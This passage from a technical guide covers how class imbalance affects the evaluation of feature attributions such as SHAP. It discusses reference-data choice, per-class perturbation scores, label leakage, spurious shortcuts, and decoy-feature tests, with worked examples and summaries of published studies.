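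5. **Score some attributions that ignore the classifier.** An even spread over the image, an edge detector and the raw pixel values are cheap to compute. A method that cannot beat them has not shown that it responds to the network at all.

6. **Fix the target before computing any attributions.** If both questions matter, report two scores and do not average them. In the suppressor example, integrated gradients describe $f$ exactly and also place 40% of the absolute attribution on a feature that says nothing about the label. An average of the two scores would hide both facts.

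## Choosing reference data and examples to explain when one class is rare

After fixing the target, an evaluator still has to choose the reference data and the explained set, the examples whose attributions users average to rank the features. If 8.8% of hospital patients die, random samples for both will consist mostly of survivors. Some researchers balance the two sets so that half the patients in each died. Balancing doesn't change the classifier, but it can reverse the ranking of the features.

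### Class shares as weights

In a linear model with independent features, the reference data affect SHAP's attribution, $w_i(x_i - \mathrm{E}[x_i])$, only through the mean. Let the minority class make up a share $p$ of these data, and let the feature average $m_1$ in the minority class and $m_0$ in the majority class. Then

$$\phi_i = w_i\,\big[x_i - p\,m_1 - (1-p)\,m_0\big].$$

Changing $p$ shifts a feature's attribution by the same amount for every example, and has no effect if the feature's mean is the same in both classes.

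Merrick and Taly (2019), in *The Explanation Game*, prove a result that covers other classifiers too. Suppose that a single reference example supplies the values of all absent features, and compute the Shapley values. The attribution for a whole reference set is the average of these single-reference attributions, so the examples can be grouped by class:

$$\phi(x) = p\,\phi_{\text{min}}(x) + (1-p)\,\phi_{\text{maj}}(x).$$

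Here $\phi_{\text{min}}$ is the attribution computed with only minority examples as reference data, and $\phi_{\text{maj}}$ is the attribution computed with only majority examples. Each is weighted by its class's share of the reference data. This split holds when the values filled in for absent features are chosen independently of the features present, but not when they must be consistent with those features. The expected gradients of Erion and colleagues split in the same way.

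A feature's attribution can be large relative to a small group in the reference data but close to zero relative to all the data, because the group has little weight in the average. One of Merrick and Taly's models predicts whether a person earns more than $50,000 a year, and they explain its low output for someone without capital gains. The capital gains feature has an attribution of −0.70 relative to a group of people with high capital gains, who make up 4.4% of the reference data. Relative to all the reference data, its attribution is only −0.03, and nearly all of that comes from the small group (0.044 × −0.70 ≈ −0.03).

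SHAP also gives little credit to a value that most reference examples share. Merrick and Taly imagine a moving company whose model recommends only men who are good at lifting. In the reference data, 90% are men and half are good at lifting. For a man who is good at lifting, SHAP gives 0.45 to lifting and 0.05 to being male, although the model requires both.

### A worked example with two features

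Suppose a classifier computes the score $f(x) = x_A + x_B$. Feature A is 1 for every minority example and 0 for every majority example. Feature B is $+0.3$ or $-0.3$, equally often in both classes, so it is a decoy, but the classifier still uses it. The reference mean is $p$ for A and 0 for B. Feature A therefore gets an attribution of $1-p$ in a minority example and $-p$ in a majority example, while B always gets $\pm 0.3$.

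SHAP users usually rank features by their mean absolute attribution over the explained set. If the minority share of that set is $q$, the mean for A is

$$q\,(1-p) + (1-q)\,p = p + q - 2pq,$$

and the mean for B is 0.30 whatever the shares.

| Minority share of reference data | Minority share of explained set | Mean for A | Mean for B | Ranked first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8.8% | 8.8% | 0.16 | 0.30 | B |
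| 50% | 8.8% | 0.50 | 0.30 | A |
| 8.8% | 50% | 0.50 | 0.30 | A |
| 50% | 50% | 0.50 | 0.30 | A |

Balancing either the reference data or the explained set is enough to reverse the ranking here, and balancing both has no further effect. A's mean absolute attribution is 0.50 whichever set is balanced, but the individual attributions differ. With balanced reference data, A gets 0.5 in every minority example and −0.5 in every majority example. With natural reference data and a balanced explained set, it gets 0.912 and −0.088, and the absolute values happen to average 0.50. Balancing the reference data therefore nearly halves A's attribution in minority examples, while balancing the explained set changes only the proportions of minority and majority examples in the average.

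Both rankings are correct. When patients are sampled at their natural class frequencies, B varies slightly more than A (variance 0.090 against 0.080), so it accounts for more of the variation in the classifier's output. Only A separates the classes. If both sets have the same minority share, A ranks first once that share exceeds about 18%.

### BalanceSHAP and the prediction of deaths in intensive care

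Liu, Ning and colleagues (2022), in *Balanced background and explanation data are needed in explaining deep learning models*, recommend balancing the classes in both the background data and the explanation data. They tested this on MIMIC-III, a public database of intensive care at a Boston hospital between 2001 and 2012, which covers 44,918 patients, 8.8% of whom died. A multilayer perceptron predicted death from 21 continuous variables such as age, blood pressure and laboratory values. Its AUROC on the test set was 0.827 (95% confidence interval 0.814 to 0.841). They computed the attributions with Deep SHAP.

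Liu and colleagues drew the reference data from the training set, with either 8.8% or 50% deaths. They explained predictions for either all 8,982 patients in the validation set or a balanced selection of 1,579. (The paper gives the validation set a tenth of the data, but 8,982 is a fifth, so the validation and test shares may have been swapped.) For the balanced selection, they kept every patient who had died, sorted the survivors into three clusters of similar patients, and drew equally from each cluster to keep every type of survivor represented. Using the smaller set also cut the computing time from 17 minutes to under 4.

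Part of Liu and colleagues' evidence comes from beeswarm plots, which have one row per feature and one dot per explained patient. A dot's position shows the attribution and its colour shows the feature's value, so a row normally shows a trend, such as higher age going with a higher predicted risk. With unbalanced data, they marked 14 dots that broke the trend in their row. After they balanced the reference data, 11 of the 14 followed the trend. After they balanced the explained set as well, only one still broke it. That dot belonged to a patient with the fourth-highest chloride level, and its attribution became normal when they substituted the chloride value of a similar patient. They interpreted this dot as a genuine outlier and the other 13 as noise due to imbalance.

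They also checked whether the top-ranked variables predict death. For each $k$ from 3 to 20, they trained a new network on only the top $k$ variables of each ranking. These are some of the resulting AUROCs:

| Variables kept | Neither set balanced | Only reference data balanced | Both sets balanced |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.733 | 0.747 | 0.747 |
| 5 | 0.772 | 0.778 | 0.775 |
| 7 | 0.793 | 0.795 | 0.800 |
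| 9 | 0.812 | 0.812 | 0.812 |
| 11 | 0.814 | 0.821 | 0.820 |
| 13 | 0.827 | 0.827 | 0.826 |
| 20 | 0.830 | 0.830 | 0.830 |

Across all 18 values of $k$, balancing both sets raised AUROC eight times, left it unchanged nine times and lowered it once. The largest gain was 0.014, with three or four variables. Liu and colleagues did not test natural reference data with a balanced explained set, so their study only partly separates the effects of the two adjustments.

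### Did balancing make the attributions more reliable?

Liu and colleagues conclude that it did, but they had no ground truth for what the network uses. The beeswarm plots are weak evidence. Two of the 14 dots disappeared only when the explained set shrank, and the paper describes them as corrected. SHAP computes each patient's attributions separately, so leaving out other patients cannot correct them. The selection dropped about nine in ten survivors, and the two dots most likely belonged to patients it had removed. The documentation of *BalanceSHAP*, the software library from the study, states that balancing the explained set loses no information, which is hard to reconcile with a plot that omits more than 80% of the patients.

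The 11 dots that moved with the reference data must have done so because of interactions between variables or errors in Deep SHAP's approximation. If the network only added up separate effects of its variables, new reference data would shift every dot in a row by the same distance, and none could rejoin a trend. The network may, for example, treat high age differently in patients with a certain blood value, in which case the odd dot was correct. A simple control would have been to draw another reference set with 8.8% deaths and count how many of the 14 dots still moved, but the study doesn't report one.

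The retrained networks are better evidence, but mainly that balancing helps pick variables for a smaller model. They are weak evidence about whether the attributions describe the original network. In the two-feature example, the natural ranking puts B first and the balanced ranking puts A first. A classifier trained on B alone would have an AUROC of 0.5, while one trained on A would reach 1. The retraining test would therefore favour balancing even though the natural attributions are exact, because AUROC gives the two classes equal weight, as balanced data do.

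Even for picking variables, the gain is uncertain. It is about as large as the margin of error of the full network's AUROC, although a comparison on the same test patients would be more precise. Liu and colleagues also tried minority shares of 20%, 30% and 40%, and with the top five variables all three did worse than no balancing (AUROCs between 0.763 and 0.770, against 0.772). If balancing removed noise, one would expect some benefit before the share reached 50%.

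They also argue that unbalanced reference data give the minority class too low a baseline and probably overestimate its attributions. In the two-feature example, A gets 0.912 instead of 0.5 in a minority case. But A raises the score above the average patient's by exactly 0.912, so this is an overestimate only if we want a different comparison.

The loss weights used in training are a better argument for balancing the reference data. Liu and colleagues gave each death a weight of 0.92 and each survivor 0.08, so that the rare deaths would have enough influence on training. Deaths then carried about 53% of the total weight, so the network learned as if roughly half the patients had died. Balanced reference data are close to that weighted population. This argument would not apply to a network trained without such weights.

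### Small reference sets and later studies

Exact Shapley values describe the classifier correctly for any reference data. In practice, people use small samples, which cause a separate problem when one class is rare. A random sample of 100 patients from MIMIC-III contains about 9 deaths on average, but usually between 3 and 14. The weight $p$ therefore changes from sample to sample, and so do the few patients used to compute $\phi_{\text{min}}$.

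Yuan, Liu and colleagues (2022), in *An empirical study of the effect of background data size*, used the same database to measure how much the ranking of variables changes with the choice of reference set. They drew 100 reference sets of each size and compared the resulting rankings. A score that is 1 for identical rankings averaged 0.43 with 100 patients per set and 0.64 with 1,000. A more lenient score, which only checks whether a variable stays in the same quarter of the ranking, rose from 0.87 to 0.92. The most and least important variables moved least. These variables also stayed in place when Liu and colleagues balanced their data, so some of the changes they saw in the other variables may be sampling error.

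Hwang, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP*, found similar variation in a credit dataset where 6.7% of borrowers fell seriously behind on payments. With one trained transformer and five random reference sets of 100 rows, the top feature for the same borrower differed in 43% of pairs of runs. The usual top feature kept its place in 70% of runs on this dataset, compared with 96% to 97% on two datasets with about 30% positives. The datasets also differ in size and content, so the comparison does not prove that imbalance was the cause.

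The study's most useful result for the debate about balancing is for k-means, which replaces the reference data with a few weighted cluster centres. K-means made repeated runs agree much better. But for a decision tree on the credit data, the top three features differed from those for the full reference data by more than the study's threshold in 89% of comparisons, against 6% when random rows were used. Attributions can therefore become steadier or tidier because the model's output is being compared with a different reference.

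The MIMIC-III study does not seem to have been directly replicated. The closest follow-up is Ihalapathirana, Chandra and colleagues (2024), *Influence of Data Characteristics on Machine Learning Classification Performance*, which used records of 7,601 people with type 2 diabetes, about 8% of whom had poorly controlled blood sugar. Mean absolute attributions were larger with balanced data for all three kinds of model. However, the researchers had also retrained the models on the balanced data, which included synthetic minority examples, so the increase could come from the retraining or from balancing the data used to compute the attributions. A larger value also doesn't indicate a better attribution, since in the two-feature example it rises from 0.16 to 0.50 with no change in the model. The paper also reports steadier attributions with larger reference sets, but its printed variances for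 one feature increase from 0.0001 with 10% of the data to 0.0028 with all of it.

Most other recent work on imbalance changes the training data and hence the classifier. Rai, He and colleagues (2025) did this for lung cancer in *Evaluating XAI techniques under class imbalance using CPRD data*. *The Attribution Impossibility* reports that rankings of correlated features vary more between retrained models when classes are unequal. Neither paper helps an evaluator choose reference data for a finished classifier. *An Empirical Evaluation of Factors Affecting SHAP Explanation of Time Series Classification* (2025) found only small differences between an all-zero and an average reference, but called the effect of the reference set under-explored.

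### Natural, balanced and single-class reference data

*Rethinking XAI Evaluation* (2026) notes that tabular data rarely have a neutral reference point. Merrick and Taly accordingly advise users to state a comparison first and then pick the reference data to match. For the two-feature classifier, with deaths as the minority class, the options are:

| Reference data | Question | A, patient who died | A, survivor |
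|---|---|---|---|
| Natural mix, 8.8% deaths | Why does this score differ from the average patient's? | 0.912 | −0.088 |
| Balanced | Why does it differ from the midpoint between the two class averages? | 0.5 | −0.5 |
| Survivors only | Why does it differ from the average survivor's? | 1 | 0 |
| Deaths only | Why does it differ from that of the average patient who died? | 0 | −1 |

**Natural reference data** suit a hospital that wants to know why the network rates a patient above the usual risk on the ward. *RelShap* (2026) supports this choice indirectly. It treats the difference between the training data and the full dataset as negligible when both have the same distribution, and warns about reference data that differ from the training data. Reference data in which deaths are raised from 8.8% to 50% differ in this way, unless the training used weights like those of Liu and colleagues. The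 drawback of natural reference data, raised in *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* (2020), is that no real case need have the expected output. In the two-feature example, the average score is 0.088, but every patient scores −0.3, 0.3, 0.7 or 1.3.

**Balanced reference data** suit someone who cares equally about both classes, for example when choosing variables for a short checklist to tell them apart. They also keep the comparison constant across hospitals with different death rates. But the midpoint of 0.5 doesn't describe any patient either, and no hospital has a balanced population, so these attributions don't measure departures from normal risk.

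**Single-class reference data** give the clearest contrast. Merrick and Taly explain why a model for the online lender Lending Club rejected a high earner. The model predicted a default risk of 0.28, and the threshold accepts only 15% of applications. Relative to all applicants, credit score, income and the ratio of debt to income each have an attribution of 0.00. Relative to accepted applicants, their attributions are 0.02, 0.02 and 0.03. The number of recently opened accounts ranks first in both comparisons, but the comparison with all applicants would suggest that the other three features did not matter.

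A whole class can still be a poor reference for explaining one person's prediction. Albini, Long and colleagues (2021), in *Counterfactual Shapley Additive Explanations*, therefore compare a rejected applicant only with similar applicants whom the model accepted. In one of their constructed cases, a feature counts in the applicant's favour relative to the training set but against the applicant relative to these similar applicants. On three public datasets, their method scored best at showing people what to change, on a measure they had designed for that purpose. *Explaining Deep Learning-based Anomaly Detection in Energy Consumption Data* (2025) likewise uses reference rows that resemble the anomaly being explained.

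Albini and colleagues also distinguish examples with a different label from examples with a different prediction. This distinction matters when one class is rare, because many patients whom a classifier flags as likely to die will survive. Reference data are better chosen by prediction for questions about the classifier and by label for questions about the disease.

Because the class share is only a weight, an evaluator can compute $\phi_{\text{min}}$ and $\phi_{\text{maj}}$ once, report both, and combine them for any $p$ instead of settling on a single mix. With 500 reference patients from each class, the confidence interval for $\phi_{\text{min}}$ is less than half as wide as with the 88 deaths expected in a random sample of 1,000. The estimate for the natural mix becomes somewhat less precise because it uses fewer survivors.

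The explained set can stay at its natural size if the evaluator averages attributions within each class. With natural reference data, the mean absolute attribution of feature A is 0.912 among patients who died and 0.088 among survivors, while that of feature B is 0.30 in both groups. A therefore ranks first for the patients who died and second for the survivors. Neither A's natural average of 0.16 nor its balanced average of 0.50 shows this difference. Perturbation scores should also be averaged within each class.

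## Scoring attributions separately for each class

An average over a test set weights each class by its share of the examples. If 5% of the examples belong to the minority class, an average score of 0.95 can mean 0.95 for both classes, or 0.98 for the majority and 0.38 for the minority. Balagopalan, Zhang and colleagues (2022) found a similar problem with groups of people in *The Road to Explainability is Paved with Bias*. They measured how closely simple explanation models, including those behind LIME and SHAP, reproduced a classifier's output on data from finance, healthcare, college admissions and criminal justice. The match was up to 21% worse for disadvantaged groups than the overall average, and reweighting the groups reduced the gaps but did not eliminate them.

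In a perturbation test, the range of possible scores may be wide for one class and almost zero for the other.

### When a masked input looks like the majority class

Suppose a classifier gives a fully masked input a minority probability of 5%. Masking everything moves a typical minority example from 0.90 to 0.05 in its own class. A typical majority example starts at 0.97 in its own class and only falls to 0.95. For a test set with 50 examples of the first kind and 950 of the second, the figures are:

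| | Minority | Majority | Average over the set |
|---|---|---|---|
| Own-class output, intact input | 0.90 | 0.97 | 0.967 |
| Own-class output, fully masked input | 0.05 | 0.95 | 0.905 |
| Drop | 0.85 | 0.02 | 0.062 |
| Examples whose predicted class changes | 100% | 0% | 5% |

The average drop of 0.06 describes neither class, and neither would the 0.435 obtained by averaging over a balanced explained set, as Liu and colleagues recommend for SHAP. If the outputs stay between their starting and final values, the average area under the curve must lie between 0.905 and 0.967, however good the attributions are. An area of 0.93 would look very poor in a deletion test, where low is good, and excellent in an insertion test, where high is good.

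The average can also favour the wrong method. Suppose method P ranks the features of minority examples perfectly and those of majority examples no better than chance, and method Q does the reverse. If the chance level is halfway between the two outputs, the average deletion area is about 0.915 for P and 0.926 for Q, which favours P because a lower area is better. If the evaluator first rescales each class so that chance is 0 and a perfect ranking is 1, P averages 0.05 and Q averages 0.95. Neither average shows that each method does no better than chance on one class. Measuring log-odds instead of probabilities helps a little, since the minority drop is then about 10 times the majority drop instead of 42 times.

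The classifier in this example has done nothing wrong. With no information about an input, the best estimate of the minority probability is the share of the minority class. Real classifiers can be much worse, because masked inputs look unlike anything in their training data. Sridhar, Xue and Wong (2026), in *Missingness Bias Calibration in Feature Attribution Explanations*, show a brain scan that a vision transformer correctly classifies as "tumor". When they mask irrelevant parts of the scan, the prediction changes to "healthy" although the tumour is still visible. This is missingness bias, which researchers usually measure by comparing how often the classifier predicts each class on masked and on intact inputs:

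$$\text{bias} = \sum_c p_{\text{masked}}(c)\,\ln\frac{p_{\text{masked}}(c)}{p_{\text{intact}}(c)} .$$

The measure works poorly when one class is rare. If the classifier predicts the minority class for 5% of intact inputs and never for masked ones, it has shifted completely towards the majority class, yet the bias is only $\ln(1/0.95) = 0.05$. If it instead predicted the minority class for every masked input, the bias would be 3.0.

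Sridhar and colleagues leave the classifier unchanged and fit a small linear correction to its outputs, so that the prediction for a masked input matches the one for the intact input. On brain scans, this improved the feature rankings from LIME and SHAP. It would not help in the invented case. A fully masked input is the same for every example, so the best-fitting correction would again return 5%. Fitting the correction on equal numbers from both classes would move the masked output to 50%. With a separate correction for each amount of masking, the drops would be 0.40 for the minority example and 0.47 for the majority example. These scores would be comparable, but they would describe the classifier together with its correction.

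### Class differences on real time series

Baer, Grau and colleagues (2025), in *Class-Dependent Perturbation Effects in Evaluating Time Series Attributions*, looked for such differences in four public datasets. They trained two kinds of neural network, ResNet and InceptionTime, and tested five attribution methods on 300 examples per class. They replaced up to half of each series, once starting with the highest attributions and once with the lowest. The degradation score is the average gap between the two curves:

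$$\text{DS} = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m}\big(q_i^{\text{lowest first}} - q_i^{\text{highest first}}\big),$$

where $q_i$ is the probability of the explained class after step $i$. The score runs from −1 to 1, and its chance level is 0.

On the two-class dataset FordB, the better methods scored well for class 1 but around zero for class 0. Baer and colleagues suggest that the network associates the replacement value with one class. Putting that value into an example of the same class would then support the prediction, even if the attribution had found the right time points. This explanation fits the finding that the differences between classes changed considerably with the replacement value.

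They also propose a score that penalises class differences, $\text{DS} - \tfrac12|\text{DS}_1 - \text{DS}_0|$ for two classes. With equal numbers per class, this equals the lower of the two class means. For occlusion on FordA, with InceptionTime and zero as the replacement value, the average was 0.205 and the adjusted score was −0.001. One class therefore averaged about 0.41 and the other about zero. FordA's classes are almost equal in size, so a gap like this can occur without class imbalance. On Wafer, where the smaller class has about 10% of the examples, the same set-up gave an average of 0.278 and an adjusted score of 0.016.

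The adjusted score can be misleading when the evaluated classes differ in size. In the invented case, even a perfect attribution would score about $0.06 - 0.415 = -0.35$, which looks like a failure. Reporting the two class means avoids this problem.

### Synthetic series with known feature locations

With real data, one cannot tell whether the attributions are worse for one class or the perturbation test treats the classes differently. *Why Do Class-Dependent Evaluation Effects Occur with Time Series Feature Attributions?* (Baer, Grau and colleagues, 2025) therefore uses synthetic series of 150 time points, each consisting of random noise and one pattern at a random position. There are eight datasets, two for each type of pattern (a level shift, a pulse, a sine wave or a rising trend). The pattern in class 1 is twice as strong as in class 0 in one of the two datasets, and twice as long in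 the other, covering 60 points instead of 30. Each dataset has 1,000 training series and equal class sizes.

They trained ResNet and InceptionTime again, and all but one of the networks reached at least 90% accuracy. They then computed gradients, integrated gradients and occlusion, and scored each attribution in two ways. One was the degradation score, with zeros or random noise as replacement values. The other was the AUPRC for finding the time points of the pattern, corrected for chance:

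$$\text{AUPRC}' = \frac{\text{AUPRC} - \text{share of relevant points}}{1 - \text{share of relevant points}} .$$

The correction matters here because the pattern fills 20% of some series and 40% of others, and it matters more for images with few relevant pixels.

Attributions for class 1, which had the stronger or longer pattern, had better location scores in seven of the eight datasets, but attributions for class 0 had better degradation scores in six. Within each class, the rank correlation between the two scores ranged from −0.18 to 0.29, so the degradation score was a poor indicator of whether an attribution had found the pattern.

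The separate results for the two networks give a clue to the cause. These are the scores of integrated gradients for rising trends of different strength, with zero as the replacement value:

| Network | Location score, weak trend | Location score, strong trend | Degradation score, weak trend | Degradation score, strong trend |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet | 0.07 | 0.28 | 0.45 | 0.05 |
| InceptionTime | 0.45 | 0.59 | −0.01 | 0.72 |

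Both networks learned from the same data, and the location score is better for the strong trend in both. But the degradation score is better for opposite classes in the two networks. This is probably because every training series contained a pattern, so neither network learned how to classify a series without one, and the two may assign such a series to different classes.

The experiments show that a difference in pattern strength or length is enough to make both scores differ between classes. Neither study varied the class ratio, so their results don't show how much imbalance adds to these differences. The location score also assumes that a good attribution covers the whole pattern, but a network may need only the pattern's edges. This probably explains the low scores for level shifts. In the datasets with patterns of different lengths, the perturbation test removed 30 points from one class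 and 60 from the other, which makes those degradation scores harder to compare.

### Label leakage

Scores by class also depend on which class each attribution explains. *Don't be fooled* (Jethani, Saporta and Ranganath, 2023) shows that explaining the true class, as many evaluators do, can inflate the result. In its example, a discharge summary that includes the note "pt denies chest pain" implies a 55% chance that the patient will return to hospital. An attribution for "readmission" gives the word "denies" a low score because it counts against that class. Someone who sees only the top-scoring words reads "chest pain", so the risk appears to be 80%.

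The choice of class has then revealed part of the answer. Suppose that the features supporting readmission, taken alone, imply a probability of 0.80 for it, and that those against it imply 0.75 for no readmission. If the evaluator always shows the features that support the true class, the average log-likelihood of the true class is

$$0.55 \ln 0.80 + 0.45 \ln 0.75 = -0.25 .$$

With all the features it is $0.55 \ln 0.55 + 0.45 \ln 0.45 = -0.69$. The subset appears to predict better than the whole record because the label was used to select it. Jethani and colleagues call this label leakage. They tested seven common methods on electrocardiograms, retinal photographs and discharge summaries. On all three datasets, many of the methods selected features that appeared to predict better than the full input.

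The problem is especially awkward for a rare disease. If the classifier misses a patient, an attribution for the true class highlights whatever evidence there was for the disease, which makes the miss look like a near success. Explaining the predicted class prevents leakage of the true label on average, but the attribution can still make the prediction look more certain than it is, and missed patients get an explanation for "healthy". Another option is to explain the same class, such as the disease, for every patient. Jethani and colleagues consider this appropriate when the goal is to find what raises or lowers the probability of that class.

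They also propose distribution-aware methods, which look for features that reproduce the whole set of class probabilities. Their SHAP-KL computes Shapley values with

$$v(S) = -D_{\text{KL}}\big(p(y \mid x)\,\|\,p(y \mid x_S)\big),$$

where $x_S$ contains only the features in $S$ and $D_{\text{KL}}$ measures the difference between two probability distributions. In the discharge summary, "denies" would now get credit because leaving it out changes the probabilities.

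These methods need a second network trained on randomly masked inputs, and one of them, REAL-X, could not be trained successfully on the discharge summaries. A SHAP-KL score doesn't show which class a feature supports. When the other methods explained the predicted class, distribution-aware methods did best on electrocardiograms and retinal photographs, but LIME and a variant of SHAP did best on text. Distribution-aware methods also don't remove the difference between classes. In the invented case, full masking changes $v$ by 2.4 for the minority example and by 0.005 for the majority example.

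### Shortcuts learned from a small minority class

A strange attribution for a rare class may be an accurate report of a bad classifier. Hackstein and Bender (2025), in *Imbalanced Classification through the Lens of Spurious Correlations*, explain why such classifiers are likely. Take a yes-or-no feature that has nothing to do with the class and is present in half of all examples. The probability that all $n$ minority examples have the same value is

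$$2^{1-n},$$

or about 0.2% for ten examples. Among 20,000 such features, about 39 would match in all ten by chance. Majority examples can expose the coincidence, since about half of them will have the same value. They are less help against a cue that is rare in the majority class, such as a copyright tag on photographs.

Hackstein and Bender tested this with ResNet18, a neural network, on tissue images from different hospitals. They gave the minority class 100 images and arranged the data so that one hospital feature occurred in 90% of them and in 10% of the majority images. With equal class sizes, the network relied partly on the hospital's colouring. Adding majority images improved performance at first, but it fell again when they outnumbered minority images 30 to 1.

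In some of their other results, the number of minority examples mattered more than the ratio. On portraits sorted by whether the person smiles, a plain network with 100 minority and 1,000 majority examples had an F1 score (the harmonic mean of precision and recall) of 77.2%. Tripling the majority class lowered the score to 74.9%, while doubling both classes, which kept the ratio at ten to one, raised it from 77.2% to 84.5%.

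*The Attribution Impossibility* varied the class ratio in synthetic data with two groups of five correlated features. With equal classes, the order of the two features was unstable across 30 models in 7 of the 20 within-group pairs. The number of unstable pairs rose to 19 at a class ratio of 1 to 3 and to all 20 at 1 to 5. According to the paper, a small minority class allows more models to perform nearly equally well while using the features differently, so faithful attributions differ too.

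### Stability for rare events

*Assessing reliability of explanations in unbalanced datasets* (Vascotto, Blasone and colleagues, 2025) tests the stability of attributions for a neural network that predicts frost damage in Poland from eight weather variables. Frost occurred in about 1% of the records. On a test set with about 300 frost cases, the network's F1 score was 1.00 for the majority class and 0.51 for frost.

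The stability score was the average rank correlation between a record's attribution and those of slightly altered copies. Vascotto and colleagues made some copies by adding random noise and others by moving each record about 5% of the way towards a typical record from a nearby cluster, to keep those copies realistic. Random noise reduced stability more for frost than for the majority class. An evaluator who used only random noise could therefore mistake the network's behaviour on unrealistic weather for a fault in the attribution method.

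With realistic copies, stability for frost averaged 0.98 for DeepLIFT, 0.89 for integrated gradients and 0.77 for LRP, which sometimes returned only zeros. These figures leave out copies that changed the predicted class, so they don't cover the cases closest to the decision boundary. They also don't measure whether the attributions are correct. The study used one dataset and did not vary the class ratio.

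### Stability with resampled training data

Many developers balance the training data with SMOTE, which creates synthetic minority examples by interpolating between real ones. Văduva, Oprea and Bâra (2026), in *Measuring the Fragility of Trust*, studied its effect on SHAP attributions with a stability score called CIES. They add 3% noise to the numerical features of an example, repeat this 20 times, and compute

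$$\text{CIES} = \max\left(0,\; 1 - \frac{\text{average weighted change in the attributions}}{\text{weighted size of the original attributions}}\right).$$

Each feature's weight is inversely proportional to its rank, so changes in the top features count most. A score of 1 means nothing changed.

All four models in the study consist of decision trees, so the results may not apply to neural networks. Across three business datasets, SMOTE lowered the average CIES in 9 of 12 comparisons. The largest falls were in the dataset with the rarest positives, where 16% of employees had left their company:

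| Model | F1, original data | F1, SMOTE | CIES, original data | CIES, SMOTE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random forest | 0.172 | 0.333 | 0.936 | 0.772 |
| XGBoost | 0.394 | 0.448 | 0.808 | 0.761 |
| LightGBM | 0.375 | 0.448 | 0.936 | 0.700 |
| CatBoost | 0.333 | 0.394 | 0.961 | 0.867 |

Văduva and colleagues warn that resampling may make explanations less trustworthy. But the original random forest was 83.7% accurate, slightly worse than predicting that everybody stays. Its attributions may have been stable because it hardly responded to signs that someone would leave. The study also averaged CIES over 100 random test cases without separating the classes. Only about 16 of these would be people who left, so the fall in stability may mostly concern those who stayed.

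The effect was small on German Credit, another of the three datasets. *The Hidden Cost of Resampling* (2026) used the same data under the name credit-g, also with boosted trees, and found that SMOTE left the overall SHAP ranking almost unchanged, with a rank correlation of 0.96, but distorted the predicted probabilities. In perturbation tests, resampling can change the model's output for both masked and intact inputs, so a change in the degradation score after resampling is weak evidence that the attributions themselves became better or worse.

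### Telling a shortcut from a misreport

Suppose that 90 of 100 minority images have a printed tag in one corner, and a heatmap for the minority class highlights it. To find out whether the network uses the tag, the evaluator can paint over it in minority images, paste it into majority images, and record the outputs:

| | Heatmap highlights the tag | Heatmap does not highlight the tag |
|---|---|---|
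| **Changing the tag changes the output** | The classifier uses a shortcut, and the attribution reports it | The classifier uses a shortcut, and the attribution misses it |
| **Changing the tag has no effect** | The attribution probably misreports the classifier | No sign of either fault |

Painting over a corner can itself push the output towards the majority class, so the evaluator should also cover an area of the same size elsewhere and compare the two effects. Pasting the tag into majority images is a useful second check, because a minority image may contain another cue that keeps the output high after the tag is covered.

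Hackstein and Bender use a related test that needs no heatmap. They alter an image just enough to change the network's prediction and then ask an expert whether the true class has changed. If it hasn't, the network relied on something irrelevant. Adding the altered images with correct labels to the training data raised the F1 score on the portraits from 77.6% to 89.6%. In these experiments, networks trained on better data replaced the expert, so some of the gain may come from what those networks had learned.

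Comparing recall for minority images with and without the tag is even simpler, but only ten minority images lack it. If the network recognises five of them, the 95% confidence interval for recall runs from 24% to 76%. A few more minority images without the tag would help more than thousands more majority images.

### A table for reporting

Results are easier to interpret when the evaluator separates examples by true class and by whether the prediction was right. The following invented results extend the earlier case to 1,000 test examples, including some mistakes. Each attribution explains the predicted class, and the outputs are the probabilities of that class:

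| True class | Prediction | Count | Output, intact | Output, masked | Mean degradation score | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minority | Correct | 30 | 0.90 | 0.05 | 0.42 | 0.35 to 0.49 |
| Minority | Wrong | 20 | 0.80 | 0.95 | 0.05 | −0.02 to 0.12 |
| Majority | Correct | 930 | 0.97 | 0.95 | 0.010 | 0.009 to 0.011 |
| Majority | Wrong | 20 | 0.70 | 0.05 | 0.30 | 0.21 to 0.39 |

The rows show that the attributions work well for examples that the classifier assigns to the minority class, whether rightly or wrongly, although the overall average of 0.03 would suggest that they are barely better than chance. For correctly classified majority examples, the outputs leave almost no room for a higher score, so the evaluator should repeat the test with a replacement value that moves the prediction towards the minority class. For missed minority examples, the interval includes zero,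 and masking raises the output because it removes the evidence for the true class.

The caption should state which class the attributions explain, what replaced the removed features and how the evaluator computed the intervals. If several examples come from one patient, the evaluator should compute the intervals with the patient as the unit, since repeated scans add less information than new patients. If there are 20 missed minority examples, halving the width of their interval would take about 80 in total.

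## Testing whether attributions find a few relevant features among many

A cancer study may measure 20,000 genes, of which only a handful matter, and researchers often use attributions to look for those few. To test whether this works, an evaluator can mix a few relevant features with many irrelevant ones and count how many of the relevant features the attribution ranks at the top. This count is hard to interpret because an attribution cannot identify features that the classifier never learned to use.

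### The decoy-feature test step by step

Passemiers, Folco and colleagues (2023), in *How Good Neural Networks Interpretation Methods Really Are?*, ran the test as follows:

1. They generated 1,000 examples whose features are random numbers between 0 and 1.
2. They computed the labels from 2, 4 or 6 of the features and set the thresholds so that each class got half of the examples. All other features are decoys.
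3. They raised the total number of features, $m$, in steps from the relevant ones alone to 2,048.
4. At each size they used six-fold cross-validation, which means training on five sixths of the examples, holding out the rest, and repeating this until every example has been in the held-out part once.
5. They computed attributions for the held-out examples and averaged the absolute values, which gives one ranking of the features per fold.
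6. They counted how many of the $p$ relevant features were among the $p$ highest ranked. This share is the best-$p$ score.

Two of the label rules use two features each. In the dataset RING, an example is positive if its first two features mark a point on a ring around the centre of a square:

$$\left|\sqrt{(x_1-0.5)^2+(x_2-0.5)^2}-0.35\right| \le 0.1151 .$$

In XOR, short for "exclusive or", it is positive if one feature is above 0.5 and the other below:

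$$(x_1-0.5)(0.5-x_2)\ge 0 .$$

RING+XOR has four relevant features, and an example is positive if it satisfies either the RING rule or the XOR rule. RING+XOR+SUM adds two more features, and an example is also positive if their sum is large.

A random ranking puts each relevant feature in the top $p$ with probability $p/m$, so the chance level for 2 relevant features among 2,048 is about 0.1%. But with no decoys, every ranking scores 100%. Passemiers and colleagues summarise each method by its average over all sizes, and for RING and XOR, with 11 sizes from 2 to 2,048, the chance level of that average is

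$$\frac{1}{11}\left(1+\frac12+\frac14+\dots+\frac1{1024}\right)\approx 18\% .$$

### Results on RING and XOR

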